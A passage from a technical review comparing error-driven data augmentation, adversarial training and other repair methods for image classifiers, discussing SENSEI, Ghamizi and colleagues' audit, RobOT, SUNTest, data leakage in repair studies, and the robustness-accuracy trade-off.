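Once the network handles an image well, searching for failures among its variants is often no longer useful. A selective version of SENSEI skips an image when none of its variants has a loss above 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9% for the correct label. It resumes the search if the loss rises above that threshold. This cut training time by an average of 25% compared with worst-of-ten training. Robust accuracy was 0.6 to 2.1 points lower than with the full version, but higher than with worst-of-ten training on every dataset. Skipping saved no time for the face networks, because age is hard to judge from a photograph and few images became easy enough to skip.

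Gao and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which skipped an image as soon as the network classified all its current variants correctly. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 69.4% to 49.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, faces and house numbers, the looser rule gave worse results than the fixed set of failures.

The looser rule resembles error-driven augmentation repeated in every epoch, since the search continues only where the network makes mistakes. Its poor results suggest that much of SENSEI's benefit comes from hard variants that the network already classifies correctly but with low confidence. Part of the drop may simply occur because the network can classify ten variants of an image correctly and still fail on untested ones.

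### A fixed or an updated opponent

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) controlled for more of these differences, although it used text, and people wrote the failures. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Over 20 rounds, three groups of paid workers wrote sentences about the same ten paragraphs. One group earned a bonus for sentences that fooled a language model, which stayed the same throughout. A second group had the same incentive, but the researchers retrained its model after each round on everything the group had written. The third group wrote without a model.

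Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, and other workers checked the labels. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of one starting model on the three collections, using the same settings. They tested the resulting models on about 1,000 sentences that language researchers had written without trying to fool any model. Unlike the fixed set for SENSEI, the collection written against the unchanged model was as large as the others and was used for as much training.

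Data collected with the updated model was still the best for training. A network trained on it reached 84.4% accuracy, significantly higher than networks trained on data collected with the unchanged model (p < 0.05) or with no model (p < 0.01). Quantity can't explain this, because the group with the updated model had the fewest sentences left after the label check. When the researchers fine-tuned a newer language model on the same collections, the order was the same but the differences were small: 85.8% for data collected with the updated model, 84.6% with the unchanged one and 83.1% with none.

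The unchanged model remained about equally easy to fool, so the group writing against it could probably keep using the same tricks. The updated model became harder to fool, and the sentences written against it became more complex. But the advantage took time to appear, and in the first four rounds, sentences written without a model gave the best results. None of the three collections clearly helped on two other test sets with different texts, so renewing the search did not produce a generally better model.

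### Attacking a network after one repair

In their 2020 evaluation of simple retraining, Thakur and colleagues attacked the repaired network again with both DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. After retraining on 50,000 Carlini-Wagner images, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 90.8% of similar held-out images. But a new attack on the retrained network still succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 100% before the repair.

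Storing more failures barely helped against attacks that used the retrained network's gradients. Thakur and colleagues found that, with the single-step fast gradient sign method, increasing the number of stored images from 9,000 to 50,000 reduced the success rate of a new attack only from 47.8% to 44.7%. The same increase halved the success rate of the attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image, from 26% to 13%. They conclude that retraining is an easy defence in practice, because real attackers rarely have access to a network's gradients.

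That conclusion is too optimistic because an attacker doesn't need access to the inside of a network to fool it. Thakur and colleagues themselves point out that images that fool one network often fool others, so an attacker can compute gradients on a different network. An attacker can also learn from the target's answers alone. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) describes a generator network that disguises malicious programs this way. After the detector was retrained on disguised programs, it caught all of them. The researchers then retrained the generator, and the detector caught none of its new programs. They alternated the two steps ten times, so repeating the repair does not guarantee progress.

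Results from medical images support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, retrained part of a breast cancer classifier on stored adversarial examples. It then resisted 90% of the known examples, and its accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%. They report that new adversarial examples were still easy to make, but give no success rate.

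### Can a better fixed set solve the problem?

A more carefully chosen fixed set might work. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used optimisation to design one. They started from ordinary training images and repeatedly attacked a simplified mathematical model of a network. After each attack, they adjusted the images and labels so that a model fitted to them would have a lower loss under attack. Other networks could then train on the finished set as usual.

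On CIFAR-10, a small network trained on the designed set had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes attacks that don't use gradients, while the same kind of network had 26.2% after adversarial training. The designed set had appeared to work far better under 20 steps of PGD, with 67.0% robust accuracy compared with 31.5% for adversarial training.

The designed set had made the network extremely confident on the images it classified correctly. The gradient around those images almost vanished, so PGD missed harmful changes, as AutoAttack probably did with MeanSparse. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem with an earlier dataset that other researchers had built using an adversarially trained network. A small network trained on it had 52.9% robust accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. A fixed set might still work, but these results make PGD alone a poor test of one.

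### When a continuing search is worth its cost

Training with SENSEI took about six times as long as ordinary training on the three networks where Gao and colleagues compared them. The traffic-sign networks took an average of 19 minutes, which is a short time for 15 points more robust accuracy than random variants gave. The face networks took about 16 hours each, and six times the usual computation could be impractical for a much larger network.

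Searching for failures throughout training improves worst-case accuracy more than average accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations and shifts with one trained on the worst of ten random variants of each image. On randomly rotated and shifted test images, the first classified 90.9% correctly and the second 92.4%. When a grid search looked for the worst rotation and shift for each image, the gap grew to 10 points. A continuing search is therefore most useful when somebody may deliberately look for failures, or when a single unlucky angle can cause an accident. Random variants may be enough for a photo-sorting program.

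Searching at every update also requires failures that can be found quickly and labeled reliably. If finding one takes hours of simulation or a human writer, engineers can search again between rounds of training instead, as with the car detector. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, each sentence written to fool a model cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Ordinary sentences also worked better at first, so it makes sense to start with them and pay for the harder ones once progress slows.

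A fixed set of failures is reasonable for a narrow fault that nobody is likely to exploit, such as a camera that always tilts the picture by the same few degrees. The engineer should still search the repaired network once for failures, using a method that does not depend only on gradients. One search takes much less computation than searching in every epoch, and it would have shown that the apparent robustness of the designed CIFAR-10 set was not real before anyone relied on it.

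## Which method gives more robustness when both are tested on the same models?

For changes such as rotations and shifts, Gao and colleagues tested error-driven augmentation and adversarial training on the same networks in the same way, and SENSEI beat training on a fixed set of failures. For tiny pixel changes, the closest thing to such a comparison is in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023), where Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues found that adversarial training made an undefended network far more robust than any form of ordinary retraining they tried. On networks that were already robust, the results were mixed.

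### Six networks and three tests

Ghamizi and colleagues started with six trained CIFAR-10 networks of the kind that RobustBench ranks. One had only ordinary training on slightly varied images. The other five had gone through adversarial training and are named after the researchers who built them: Engstrom, Carmon, Rebuffi, Gowal28 and Gowal70. Including robust networks makes the test harder, because they leave less room for improvement than a network that gets every attacked image wrong.

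They trained each network for 40 more epochs in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning used the original training images. Other versions of ordinary fine-tuning kept half of those images and replaced the rest with PGD-altered images, images with changed colours and positions, or a small selection of the removed images. In adversarial fine-tuning, each batch combined original images with copies altered by ten steps of PGD, within the usual limit of 8/255.

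They then tested every network on 1,000 ordinary test images, on AutoAttack versions of the same images, and on 1,000 images with noise, blur and other corruptions. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so differences of one or two points mean little. Across five runs, the researchers found a standard deviation below 1%, but this reflects only the randomness of training, not the choice of test images.

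### Measures for selecting images

Generators can produce more failures than engineers have time to label or train on, so software testers have proposed measures for selecting the most useful failures. Ghamizi and colleagues took four kinds of measure from six published testing tools.

Neuron coverage, the measure behind DeepXplore, counts how many of the network's units the images activate. Surprise adequacy compares the network's internal values for an image with its values for the training images. One version estimates how likely the new values are, and another measures their distance from familiar ones. DeepGini uses only the output probabilities $p_c$:

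$$G(x)=1-\sum_{c}p_c^2$$

A high score means the network is unsure about the image. The score is 0.5 if the network gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, and about 0.02 if it gives one class 0.99 and another 0.01.

First-order loss, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *RobOT*, applies to images that an attack has already altered. For an altered image $x'$ made from an original $x_0$, it is

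$$c(x')=\max_{x\,\in\,x_0+\Delta}\big\langle x-x',\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y)\big\rangle$$

The score estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack continued inside the perturbation set $\Delta$. A score of zero means the attack has reached a peak. Wang and colleagues prefer it to the loss itself because the loss rises much more easily around some images than others, which makes raw losses hard to compare.

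Before repairing anything, Ghamizi and colleagues checked whether the measures could find errors. They split each set of 1,000 test images into 40 random groups and compared each group's score with the network's accuracy on it. The distance-based version of surprise correlated strongly with accuracy, at −0.79 to −0.93 on ordinary images and −0.94 to −0.96 on attacked ones, where −1 would be perfect.

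The other measures were unreliable. For Gowal28 on attacked images, the correlation for neuron coverage changed from −0.69 to 0.79 when the researchers raised the threshold for counting a unit as active from 0.25 to 0.5. They report that no measure was correlated with accuracy on corrupted images. Oddly, they then left distance-based surprise, the measure that was best at finding errors, out of the repair experiments.

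### Repairing an undefended network

The table gives the percentage of test images that the undefended network classified correctly before and after each repair.

| Repair | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 2.2 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with PGD images | 93.0 | 3.1 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with images selected by DeepGini | 93.1 | 1.5 | 62.3 |
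| Ordinary fine-tuning with images selected by likelihood-based surprise | 89.5 | 4.7 | 58.1 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 86.5 | 36.6 | 71.0 |

Only adversarial fine-tuning produced much robustness. It lowered clean accuracy by 8.3 points, and its robust accuracy was still below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry's network, which was trained against PGD from the start.

The gap between 3.1% and 36.6% is especially informative because both repairs used PGD images. Ghamizi and colleagues don't state whether ordinary fine-tuning used the same PGD images throughout. The images probably came from a single attack on the network before fine-tuning, as in the retraining experiments by Thakur and colleagues. If Ghamizi and colleagues had kept making new images against the current weights, the training data would have resembled that in adversarial fine-tuning, and such a large gap would be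 hard to explain.

On corrupted images, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 12.9 points without any new images. In a repair experiment that lacks this control, gains from extra training can therefore be mistaken for gains from training on failures. For example, training on images selected by DeepGini raised accuracy on corrupted images from 57.5% to 62.3%, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 70.4%. Adversarial fine-tuning did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on corrupted images, so its advantage was limited to attacked images.

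### Networks that were already robust

For the other five networks, the table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Network | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning with PGD images | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 49.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 54.2 |
| Carmon | 59.5 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 57.8 |
| Rebuffi | 66.6 | 19.7 | 23.3 | 54.5 |
| Gowal70 | 66.1 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 64.8 |
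| Gowal28 | 63.4 | 53.4 | 58.7 | 62.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the robustness of the Carmon and Rebuffi networks, and the usual tests would not have shown the loss. The Carmon network's clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.0% and its corruption accuracy from 69.2% to 73.3%, while its robust accuracy fell from 59.5% to 6.6%. Error-driven augmentation usually relies on ordinary fine-tuning, so an engineer who repairs a robust network this way could remove most of its robustness without noticing.

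Ordinary fine-tuning did not always cause this loss of robustness. The Carmon network still had 57.2% robust accuracy after fine-tuning when some of the training images were selected using neuron coverage. Its clean accuracy also hardly changed, so this version of fine-tuning may have altered the network less.

Adversarial fine-tuning preserved more robustness than ordinary fine-tuning on four of the five networks, but only the Engstrom network ended up more robust than before. The Rebuffi network lost 12 points. The Carmon and Rebuffi networks had been trained with extra unlabelled images, and fine-tuning for 40 epochs without those images may have undone some of the benefit.

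Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training always improved robustness the most, and that guiding it with selection measures made the result worse. Their results contain exceptions to the second conclusion. Gowal70 reached 66.2% when DeepGini selected images for adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 64.8% without selection. Gowal28 reached 63.9% with likelihood-based surprise, compared with 62.2% without selection. These differences could easily be due to chance, and both networks were still using adversarial training.

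Gowal70 is a more serious exception. After ordinary fine-tuning, it reached 68.5% with PGD images and 68.0% with ordinary images alone, both higher than after any form of adversarial fine-tuning. No other network behaved like this, and the researchers don't explain it. Their conclusion holds by a wide margin for the undefended network and clearly for Engstrom. Adversarial fine-tuning brought no improvement on the other four networks, so there are no gains to compare.

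### When PGD and AutoAttack disagree

A weaker attack would have changed several of these results. After adversarial fine-tuning with PGD, the formerly undefended network classified 85.0% of images correctly under that attack, almost as many as without an attack, but only 36.6% under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

The PGD result is suspect because the same network's accuracy was lower, at 68.9%, under the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). PGD can search the same perturbation set more thoroughly, so it should normally fool the network on at least as many images. Either PGD followed misleading gradients, as happened with the designed training sets of Tsilivis and colleagues, or the PGD test reused images made to fool the network before its repair. Ghamizi and colleagues don't say which.

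On four of the five robust networks, adversarial fine-tuning improved accuracy under PGD but not under AutoAttack. The Rebuffi network's accuracy, for example, rose from 70.5% to 75.2% under PGD but fell from 66.6% to 54.5% under AutoAttack. The extra training apparently made these networks better at resisting PGD in particular. This is a problem for many earlier repair studies, which tested only with PGD or FGSM.

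### Limits of the comparison

The selection measures in this experiment picked images from the existing training set, and no generator created new scenes or variations of an observed failure. The results therefore provide little evidence about other kinds of error-driven augmentation, such as the car-scene generator or DeepRepair's style transfer, which are designed for visible changes that AutoAttack doesn't make.

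Even as a test of selection, the comparison is uneven. Fine-tuning without selection used all 50,000 training images. With a selection measure, it apparently used half of them plus a tenth of the other half, or about 27,500. The researchers write that data augmentation gave every network the same amount of different data, but altered copies of one picture can't fully replace other pictures. They could have separated the effect of the measure from the effect of having fewer images by also fine-tuning with a randomly picked tenth in place of the selected one.

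Fine-tuning with first-order loss gave the worst results. It left both the undefended network and Gowal70 with clean accuracies between 9% and 13%, about what random guessing would give. This suggests that training broke down, so the results aren't good evidence about which images are useful. Ghamizi and colleagues also tested first-order loss without the rest of RobOT, which combines it with a search for new failures.

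### Positive results and their controls

Several other studies report that training on carefully chosen failures improves robustness. Wang and colleagues claim a 67.02% increase with RobOT. Durán (2023), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, recommends training first on the images the network is least sure about. Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, used DeepXplore's method on traffic signs and report accuracy gains of up to 259.2%. Guo, Tao and colleagues, in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, report that their 2025 generator, SUNTest, improved accuracy by up to 8.04% more than other generators.

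| Study | What the researchers compared the repair with | Test images kept out of the repair? | Images used to test robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DeepGini's selection and another generator | Yes | FGSM and PGD images |
| Durán | The same images in random order | Yes, but they also served to pick the best of 20 runs | Ordinary images and images from three attacks |
| Gao and Han | Unchanged images and randomly transformed images | Apparently not | Partly covered traffic signs |
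| Guo and colleagues | Three other generators, and versions of SUNTest with random choices | Yes | Ordinary images and images from four older attacks |

None of these comparisons includes adversarial training with a search at every update, so they can't show which of the two methods gives more robustness. They can show whether the choice of failures to train on matters, as long as other differences don't explain the gains.

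### Testing on the images used for the repair

Ghamizi and colleagues also examined the methods of 30 papers on testing neural networks, published in leading software engineering venues between 2018 and 2022. Only nine retrained a network. Seven of those nine tested the repaired network on the same seeds they had used to make the new training images. Two compared the repair with further training on the original data. None of the 30 papers measured whether retraining on the generated images improved accuracy under changed conditions.

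Reusing the seeds is a form of data leakage, meaning information from the test gets into the training. Suppose a generator darkens a photograph of a dog from the test set, and the engineer trains the network on the darker copy with the label "dog". The network has then learned the answer for that photograph before it is tested on the original or a newly attacked version.

Leakage between the repair and test images can reverse a conclusion. Ghamizi and colleagues repaired the Carmon network by adversarial fine-tuning on images selected using neuron coverage. Its robust accuracy was 59.5% before the repair. Afterwards, it fell to 50.4% when measured on separate images, but appeared to rise to 62.7% with leakage. For Gowal28 with DeepGini, leakage raised the measured robust accuracy from 57.6% to 96.2%, far above the best result on RobustBench.

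Gao and Han's gains seem to have this problem, because they appear to have tested the retrained network on the same images they used to retrain it. They took 1,000 German traffic signs from the test set and covered parts of them until three small networks disagreed about how to classify them. The simplest network classified 23.8% of the resulting images correctly. After they added the images to the training data and retrained the network, its accuracy rose to 85.5%, which is the 259.2% gain relative to the starting value.

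The study has better controls than most. The researchers also retrained the networks with the same number of unchanged test images, and with randomly transformed training images. Both controls raised accuracy on the covered signs only slightly, so extra training can't explain the gain. But the control networks had not trained on those covered signs, and the random transformations did not cover any part of a sign. A fairer control would have put the same number of dots in random places and then tested every network on new covered signs.

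Gao and Han labeled the failures with the original labels rather than by DeepXplore's majority vote, because they noticed that the majority of their three networks was sometimes wrong.

### Does it matter which failures an engineer chooses?

Durán's study is the best test of this because it includes a random order. It used five image datasets and small networks. After attacking a small part of each training set, the study ranked the altered and original images together by each of five measures and also at random. It then retrained each network on the first part of each ranking, trying 20 lengths.

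Most of the improvement didn't depend on the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the network started at 57.7% accuracy on a test set of half ordinary and half attacked images. Retraining from the existing weights raised accuracy to 64.1% with the random order and 66.0% with the best measure, distance-based surprise. Across the study, the best and worst orders never differed by more than 2.4 points in the same set-up.

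Durán favours measures of uncertainty, such as DeepGini, which came first in 9 of 15 comparisons and were 0.1 points behind the leader in two more. Random order did best in one comparison, where networks were retrained on CIFAR-10 with attacked images alone. The reported accuracies are somewhat too high, because the best of the 20 list lengths was chosen using the test results. The test images were attacked before retraining, so the study doesn't show how well the repaired networks would resist attacks generated afterwards.

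Selection was more useful for saving computation. On MNIST, training from scratch in DeepGini's order reached 99.2% after 11,200 of the 55,998 images, while the random order took 53,200 images to reach 98.8%. Scoring the CIFAR-10 images took 25 seconds with DeepGini, compared with almost seven hours for neuron coverage.

RobOT provides stronger evidence that retraining on some failures improves robustness more than retraining on others. Wang and colleagues ran their generator and ADAPT, which searches for high neuron coverage, for 20 minutes each on four datasets. ADAPT produced more failures, an average of 17,864 compared with RobOT's 13,667, but retraining on them improved robustness by an average of 34.2%, compared with 51.1% for RobOT's. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, at 20.5% for ADAPT and 27.4% for RobOT. Counting failures is therefore a poor way to judge a generator, although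 16 of the 30 papers that Ghamizi and colleagues audited relied on that kind of measure.

RobOT's idea of a valuable failure comes from adversarial training, which also looks for peaks in the loss. RobOT selects a mixture of images with low and high first-order losses and trains on them for 10 epochs, or 40 for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues did not make the obvious comparisons with adversarial training for the same length of time, or with training on ordinary images for the same number of epochs.

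Their tests may also have been too easy. They define robustness as accuracy after an attack on the network being tested, but their experiments seem to have used one collection of 20,000 FGSM and PGD images per dataset. If those images came from attacks on the original network, the gains only show resistance to attacks made before retraining. The networks did much worse on failures from other generators. After retraining on FGSM and PGD images, the CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified an average of only 14% to 19% of the failures from three other generators.

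SUNTest is designed to find the failures that expose a network's underlying mistakes. Guo and colleagues adapted a debugging technique that ranks lines of code by how often they run in failed tests. For each unit in one layer of the network, they count how often it is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. They call the units most closely associated with errors "suspicious".

In a check on eight networks, reversing the weights of the most suspicious tenth of the units in each lowered the error rate on ordinary and attacked images by an average of 2.9 points. Reversing more units soon increased errors, because the same units also contribute to correct answers. In one digit network, reversing 60% of the units raised the error rate from 21.1% to 72.6% on a test set with 20% attacked images. Because editing suspicious units directly is a limited way to repair a network, SUNTest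 uses them to guide a search for new training images.

The search uses 200 test images as seeds and alters them to increase the output of suspicious units, favoring images unlike those it has already made. Guo and colleagues count each pair of true and predicted classes, such as a 3 read as a 5, as one type of failure. SUNTest found on average 29 to 81 more types than each of three other generators, including RobOT. The researchers then retrained each network for five more epochs on the original and generated images together, and repeated this five times. They tested the networks on ordinary images that had not been seeds and on attacked images.

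They also replaced the suspicious units with random ones, and report that the suspicious units contributed to SUNTest's results. This is a useful control for how SUNTest searches, but it doesn't separate the effect of training on the failures from that of training for five more epochs. In the experiments by Ghamizi and colleagues, longer training alone changed some scores by more than SUNTest's largest reported lead over another generator.

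## When do the gains extend to ordinary inputs and new conditions?

Most inputs to a deployed network are ordinary, meaning that no attacker has altered them and they don't resemble the network's known failures. Retraining on failures can still change the network's answers to ordinary inputs, because the same weights produce every answer. Whether those answers get better or worse depends on what the failures have in common with ordinary inputs.

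### How a repair changes the training mixture

Suppose a training set has 100,000 images, and 2,000 of them show road signs against a low sun. If engineers add 8,000 low-sun images that the network got wrong, the share of low-sun images rises from 2% to about 9%, and errors on them count for much more in the average loss.

The network may lower its loss by correcting a flaw that also causes other errors. For example, if it has relied too much on colour, it may learn to use a sign's outline instead, which would also help it recognise signs in fog. But it may instead learn a rule that works only for the added images, leaving its other errors uncorrected.

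The added images can also conflict with inputs that the network handles well. Suppose glare makes some stop signs and speed-limit signs impossible to tell apart, and 70 out of every 100 such images show speed-limit signs. The network is most accurate if it always answers "speed limit", which is wrong 30 times. An engineer who looks only at the errors will see only stop signs. If she adds 100 similar images of stop signs to those 100 in the training data, there are now 130 stop signs and 70 speed-limit signs, so answering "stop" gives the lower loss. The repaired network then gets 70 out of every 100 real images with this glare wrong.

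All the added labels in this example are correct. The damage comes from adding failures without similar images that the network got right. Engineers can reduce this risk by also adding images of speed-limit signs in the same glare. They may still want the network to favor "stop" if missing a stop sign is much more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily.

### How much damage cancels a repair

A repair can greatly improve a network on one kind of input and still increase its total number of errors. Suppose a network fails often in a region that holds 2% of real inputs. Its error rate is 60% inside the region and 3% outside, so its total error rate is

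$$0.02\times 0.60+0.98\times 0.03=0.0414$$

or 4.14%. A repair cuts the error rate inside the region to 10%. If nothing changes outside, the total falls to 3.14%. But if the outside error rate rises above about 4.02%, the repaired network makes more errors than the original.

In general, let $q$ be the region's share of real inputs, $a$ the fall in the error rate inside it and $b$ the rise outside. The repair reduces total errors only if

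$$b<\frac{q\,a}{1-q}$$

Here the error rate outside the region can rise by up to 1.02 percentage points before the repair does more harm than good. If the region held only 0.2% of inputs, the same improvement inside it would allow a rise of just 0.1 points outside. Repairing rare failures is therefore worthwhile only if it adds very few errors elsewhere, unless each failure is much more harmful than an ordinary error. If an error inside the 2% region is ten times as harmful, the limit rises to about 10 points.

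A small test set can miss a one-point rise in the error rate outside the region. With 1,000 ordinary test images, that error rate has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the rise is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.17 points. Held-out failures don't help detect the rise, because they all come from inside the region.

The share $q$ also depends on where and when people use the network. Low sun is more common on winter afternoons, so a repair that is hardly worthwhile over a whole year could be very useful in December.

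### Fixing failures without breaking other behaviour

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, judge a repair by its effect on three groups of inputs: the observed failures, unseen failures of the same type, and other inputs on which accuracy should stay at a given level. They call a method efficient if it can fix the unseen failures using only a few observed ones. They also want engineers to be able to target one type of failure, because fixing one type can worsen another. For example, a medical network that misses fewer diseases may raise more false alarms.

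According to Tanno and colleagues, simple fine-tuning often overfits the failures and reduces accuracy on other inputs. They propose removing the influence of harmful training examples instead of adding failures to the training data:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the network on the observed failures, with a penalty on changes to weights that matter for the original training data.
2. For each original training example, compare the probability of its label before and after this fine-tuning.
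3. Select the examples whose labels have become less probable.
4. Change the original network so that it forgets these examples, again with a penalty on changes to important weights.

For a training example $z$, the score in the second step is

$$r(z)=\log p(z\mid\hat\theta)-\log p(z\mid\hat\theta_{+F})$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the original weights, $\hat\theta_{+F}$ are those of the temporary copy, and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. A positive score means that learning the failures has made the example's label less likely. If a digit network misreads 1s as 7s, for instance, the highest scores may go to 1s that someone labelled "7" by mistake.

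The researchers tested this by mislabelling training images, swapping labels such as 1 and 7 in MNIST, and cat and dog in CIFAR-10. They used half of the resulting test failures to find harmful training examples and kept the other half for testing. Using their scores, they found the mislabelled images sooner than with two earlier methods. When they removed the selected examples and fine-tuned the network on the rest, accuracy rose on the held-out failures and did not fall on the test images the original network had classified correctly.

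In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes, about 12% of the training set. Removing all the noisy images and retraining hardly fixed the failures. Using the scores to choose which images to remove worked better. This left most of the noisy images in the training set and removed others, including badly written digits and close-up views of vehicles.

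As with the car detector, almost any change to the weights would fix some of the held-out failures and break some correct answers. Tanno and colleagues controlled for this by also removing training examples at random, which fixed fewer failures. Other repair studies could use a similar control. For example, if a repair fixes a network's answers on 3% of test images and breaks them on 2%, engineers could measure the same two percentages for a network retrained without the failures.

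The researchers did not compare removing harmful examples with adding failures, so their experiments do not show which works better. The researchers also put most of the faults into the training data themselves. Deletion is a sensible repair when existing examples teach the network something false, but it can't supply missing kinds of example. For instance, it can't teach a network to recognise the three-wheeled delivery van if the training data contain no such vans.

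### Why robustness can reduce clean accuracy

Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable when the aim is to resist attacks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for an invented classification problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The correct label $y$ is either +1 or −1, and the classifier sees one strong feature and many weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability }0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability }0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

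Each weak feature is a random number whose mean, $\eta y$, is shifted slightly towards the correct label. With $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of 10,000 of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time, because most of the randomness cancels out.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. A classifier that relies on this average will then be wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so the same change can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

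No classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this problem. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with at most 1% total error must get at least four fifths of these cases right, which it can do only by following the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, by reversing the weak ones. The classifier will then get at least four fifths of these cases wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. More generally, if its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the strong feature is right with probability $p$, then

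$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the problem itself. Tsipras and colleagues note that robustness also requires more data, a separate drawback that Schmidt and colleagues had identified earlier in 2018.

Photographs may not have this structure. People can recognise a horse despite tiny pixel changes, so many images must have features that are both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose it without them. They found some support for this in a simple classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation was below a certain threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated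 pixels made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

Their CIFAR-10 networks show a similar trade-off. Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy and at most 1% robust accuracy. The table shows the results of adversarial training against PGD on either altered images alone or equal numbers of altered and original images.

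| Largest change to each colour value | Clean accuracy, altered images only | Robust accuracy, altered images only | Clean accuracy, equal mixture | Robust accuracy, equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, adding original images recovered 5 points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 4 points. The accuracy loss is much smaller at 2/255, which is a reason for engineers to choose a perturbation set no larger than they need.

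Adversarial training can raise accuracy on ordinary inputs when there is little training data. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST, where resistance to small changes also helps a model read ordinary digits. The benefit shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss. This may be why early experiments on MNIST made adversarial training look like a way to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

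*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. By its fitted formula, the change needed to fool a network roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. One suggested reason is that telling similar dog breeds apart requires sensitivity to small details, which an attacker can exploit. But the networks also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't show that higher accuracy caused the weakness.

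The loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has become smaller for the best networks. RobustBench's leader is only about a percentage point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network on the same list, although the average loss in Bunzel's comparison was much larger. More data and computation can evidently reduce the loss, but these results don't show whether they could eliminate it.

### Shortcuts that survive small changes

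Lower accuracy on familiar images could still be worthwhile if accuracy improved in new conditions. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for expecting this trade-off. Networks often use shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label only in a particular setting. Giving up a shortcut lowers accuracy in that setting but avoids errors when the pattern no longer holds. The paper recommends training networks to favour features that cause the outcome, since these should remain useful when the surroundings change.

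Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on shortcuts only if small pixel changes can disturb them. A network that recognises cows partly by the grass around them can become highly robust to such changes and still fail to recognise a cow on sand. Training it on photographs of cows in other places would be a more direct repair.

Results on corrupted images should depend on whether the corruptions disturb the same features as the attack. In experiments by Ghamizi and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning helped an undefended CIFAR-10 network handle noise and blur about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, but it lowered accuracy on clean images much more.

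### Overfitting in adversarial training

Networks can also overfit the attacks they train on. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that as adversarial training continued, networks got better at resisting attacks on the training images but much worse at resisting attacks on new ones. This happened on house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with two kinds of perturbation set. By contrast, image networks trained in the ordinary way often keep improving, or at least do not get worse, during very long training.

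The simplest remedy is early stopping. During training, engineers regularly attack a set of validation images and keep the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on them. Rice and colleagues tried other remedies, including data augmentation and penalties that discourage complicated solutions, but none used alone was much better than early stopping.

Longer training is therefore not always a neutral control in repair experiments. If researchers fine-tune a robust network for 40 more epochs and test only the final version, overfitting may hide an earlier improvement. Besides the missing training images, overfitting could partly explain why the Rebuffi network became less robust during adversarial fine-tuning.

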